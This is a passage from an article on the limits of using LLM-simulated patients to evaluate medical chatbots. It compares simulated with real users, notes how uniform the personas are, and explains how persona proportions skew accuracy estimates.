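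The researchers repeated the experiment with language models in place of the participants, in 300 simulated conversations.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated users with a chatbot | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real people with a chatbot | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

Real people using a chatbot did no better than the control group, and were worse at naming conditions. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out necessary information. People also ignored correct suggestions.

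The simulated users were also too uniform. In 26 of 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, all ten simulated users chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one. Their accuracy also gave little indication of which scenarios people would find hard. A line fitted through the scenarios would have a slope of 1 if simulated accuracy matched human accuracy. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing an action, and zero or slightly negative for naming conditions. Each slope is based on only ten scenarios, so the uncertainty is large, but even allowing for that, the simulation doesn't look like a good predictor.

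The trial used models from 2024, and the simulated users received a scenario and two questions, without a PatientSim-style description of personality, language level or recall. Better personas might have reduced the gap. The human participants weren't ill, so the trial can't show how patients would behave when worried.

### Training tools and substitutes for people

A developer of simulated patients could reply that much of this doesn't matter for teaching. UCSF presents PatientSim as a way for trainee doctors to gain confidence with different personalities. For that purpose, an anxious patient has to be recognisably anxious and respond sensibly to the student. It doesn't matter whether 5% or 30% of real patients are like her, and a slightly exaggerated patient may even be useful to a beginner. Medical schools have always accepted this from actors who play patients. *The Average Patient*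 cites a randomised study of more than 90 novice counsellors in which practice with simulated clients improved measured skills.

This seems right for practising a particular skill, but less so for a whole course. If every simulated patient with depression has every symptom, students never learn to notice which are missing. They may also expect patients with little English to speak in four-word sentences. A training tool therefore needs to include a realistic range of patients, even if it gets their proportions wrong.

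Personas that substitute for human participants also need to appear in realistic proportions. PatientSim's model doctor was right about 94% of the overanxious patients played by Llama 3.3 but only 38% of the overly positive ones. It would be right 88% of the time if overanxious patients outnumbered overly positive ones nine to one, and 44% of the time if the ratio were reversed. PatientSim assigns its personas at random, so its overall averages don't estimate how a system would do in a real emergency department.

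If researchers knew the real proportions, they could weight each persona's results to match. But weighting can't correct a persona whose members are all alike, or add people the simulator never produces, such as those in Weatherhead and colleagues' study who put off a medication because of a video.

*From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) describes the simulated patient used to test a medical AI as part of the measurement instrument, because the patient's answers determine what evidence the AI can obtain and how easily. In *The Average Patient*, an AI interviewer placed 42% to 61% of simulated patients with real symptom profiles in the correct severity band, but only 20% to 26% of those given just a severity level. The interviewer was the same for both groups, so the difference came from the patients, but a developer could easily have blamed the interviewer.

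Some tests are useful even if their mix of personas doesn't match the real population. Matos and colleagues used five personas to test how well four models judged urgency, and found that a patient's communication style can significantly change the result. Such a test can establish that a system has this weakness as long as some real patients talk in each of these ways, but estimating how many patients it would harm requires knowing how common each style is.
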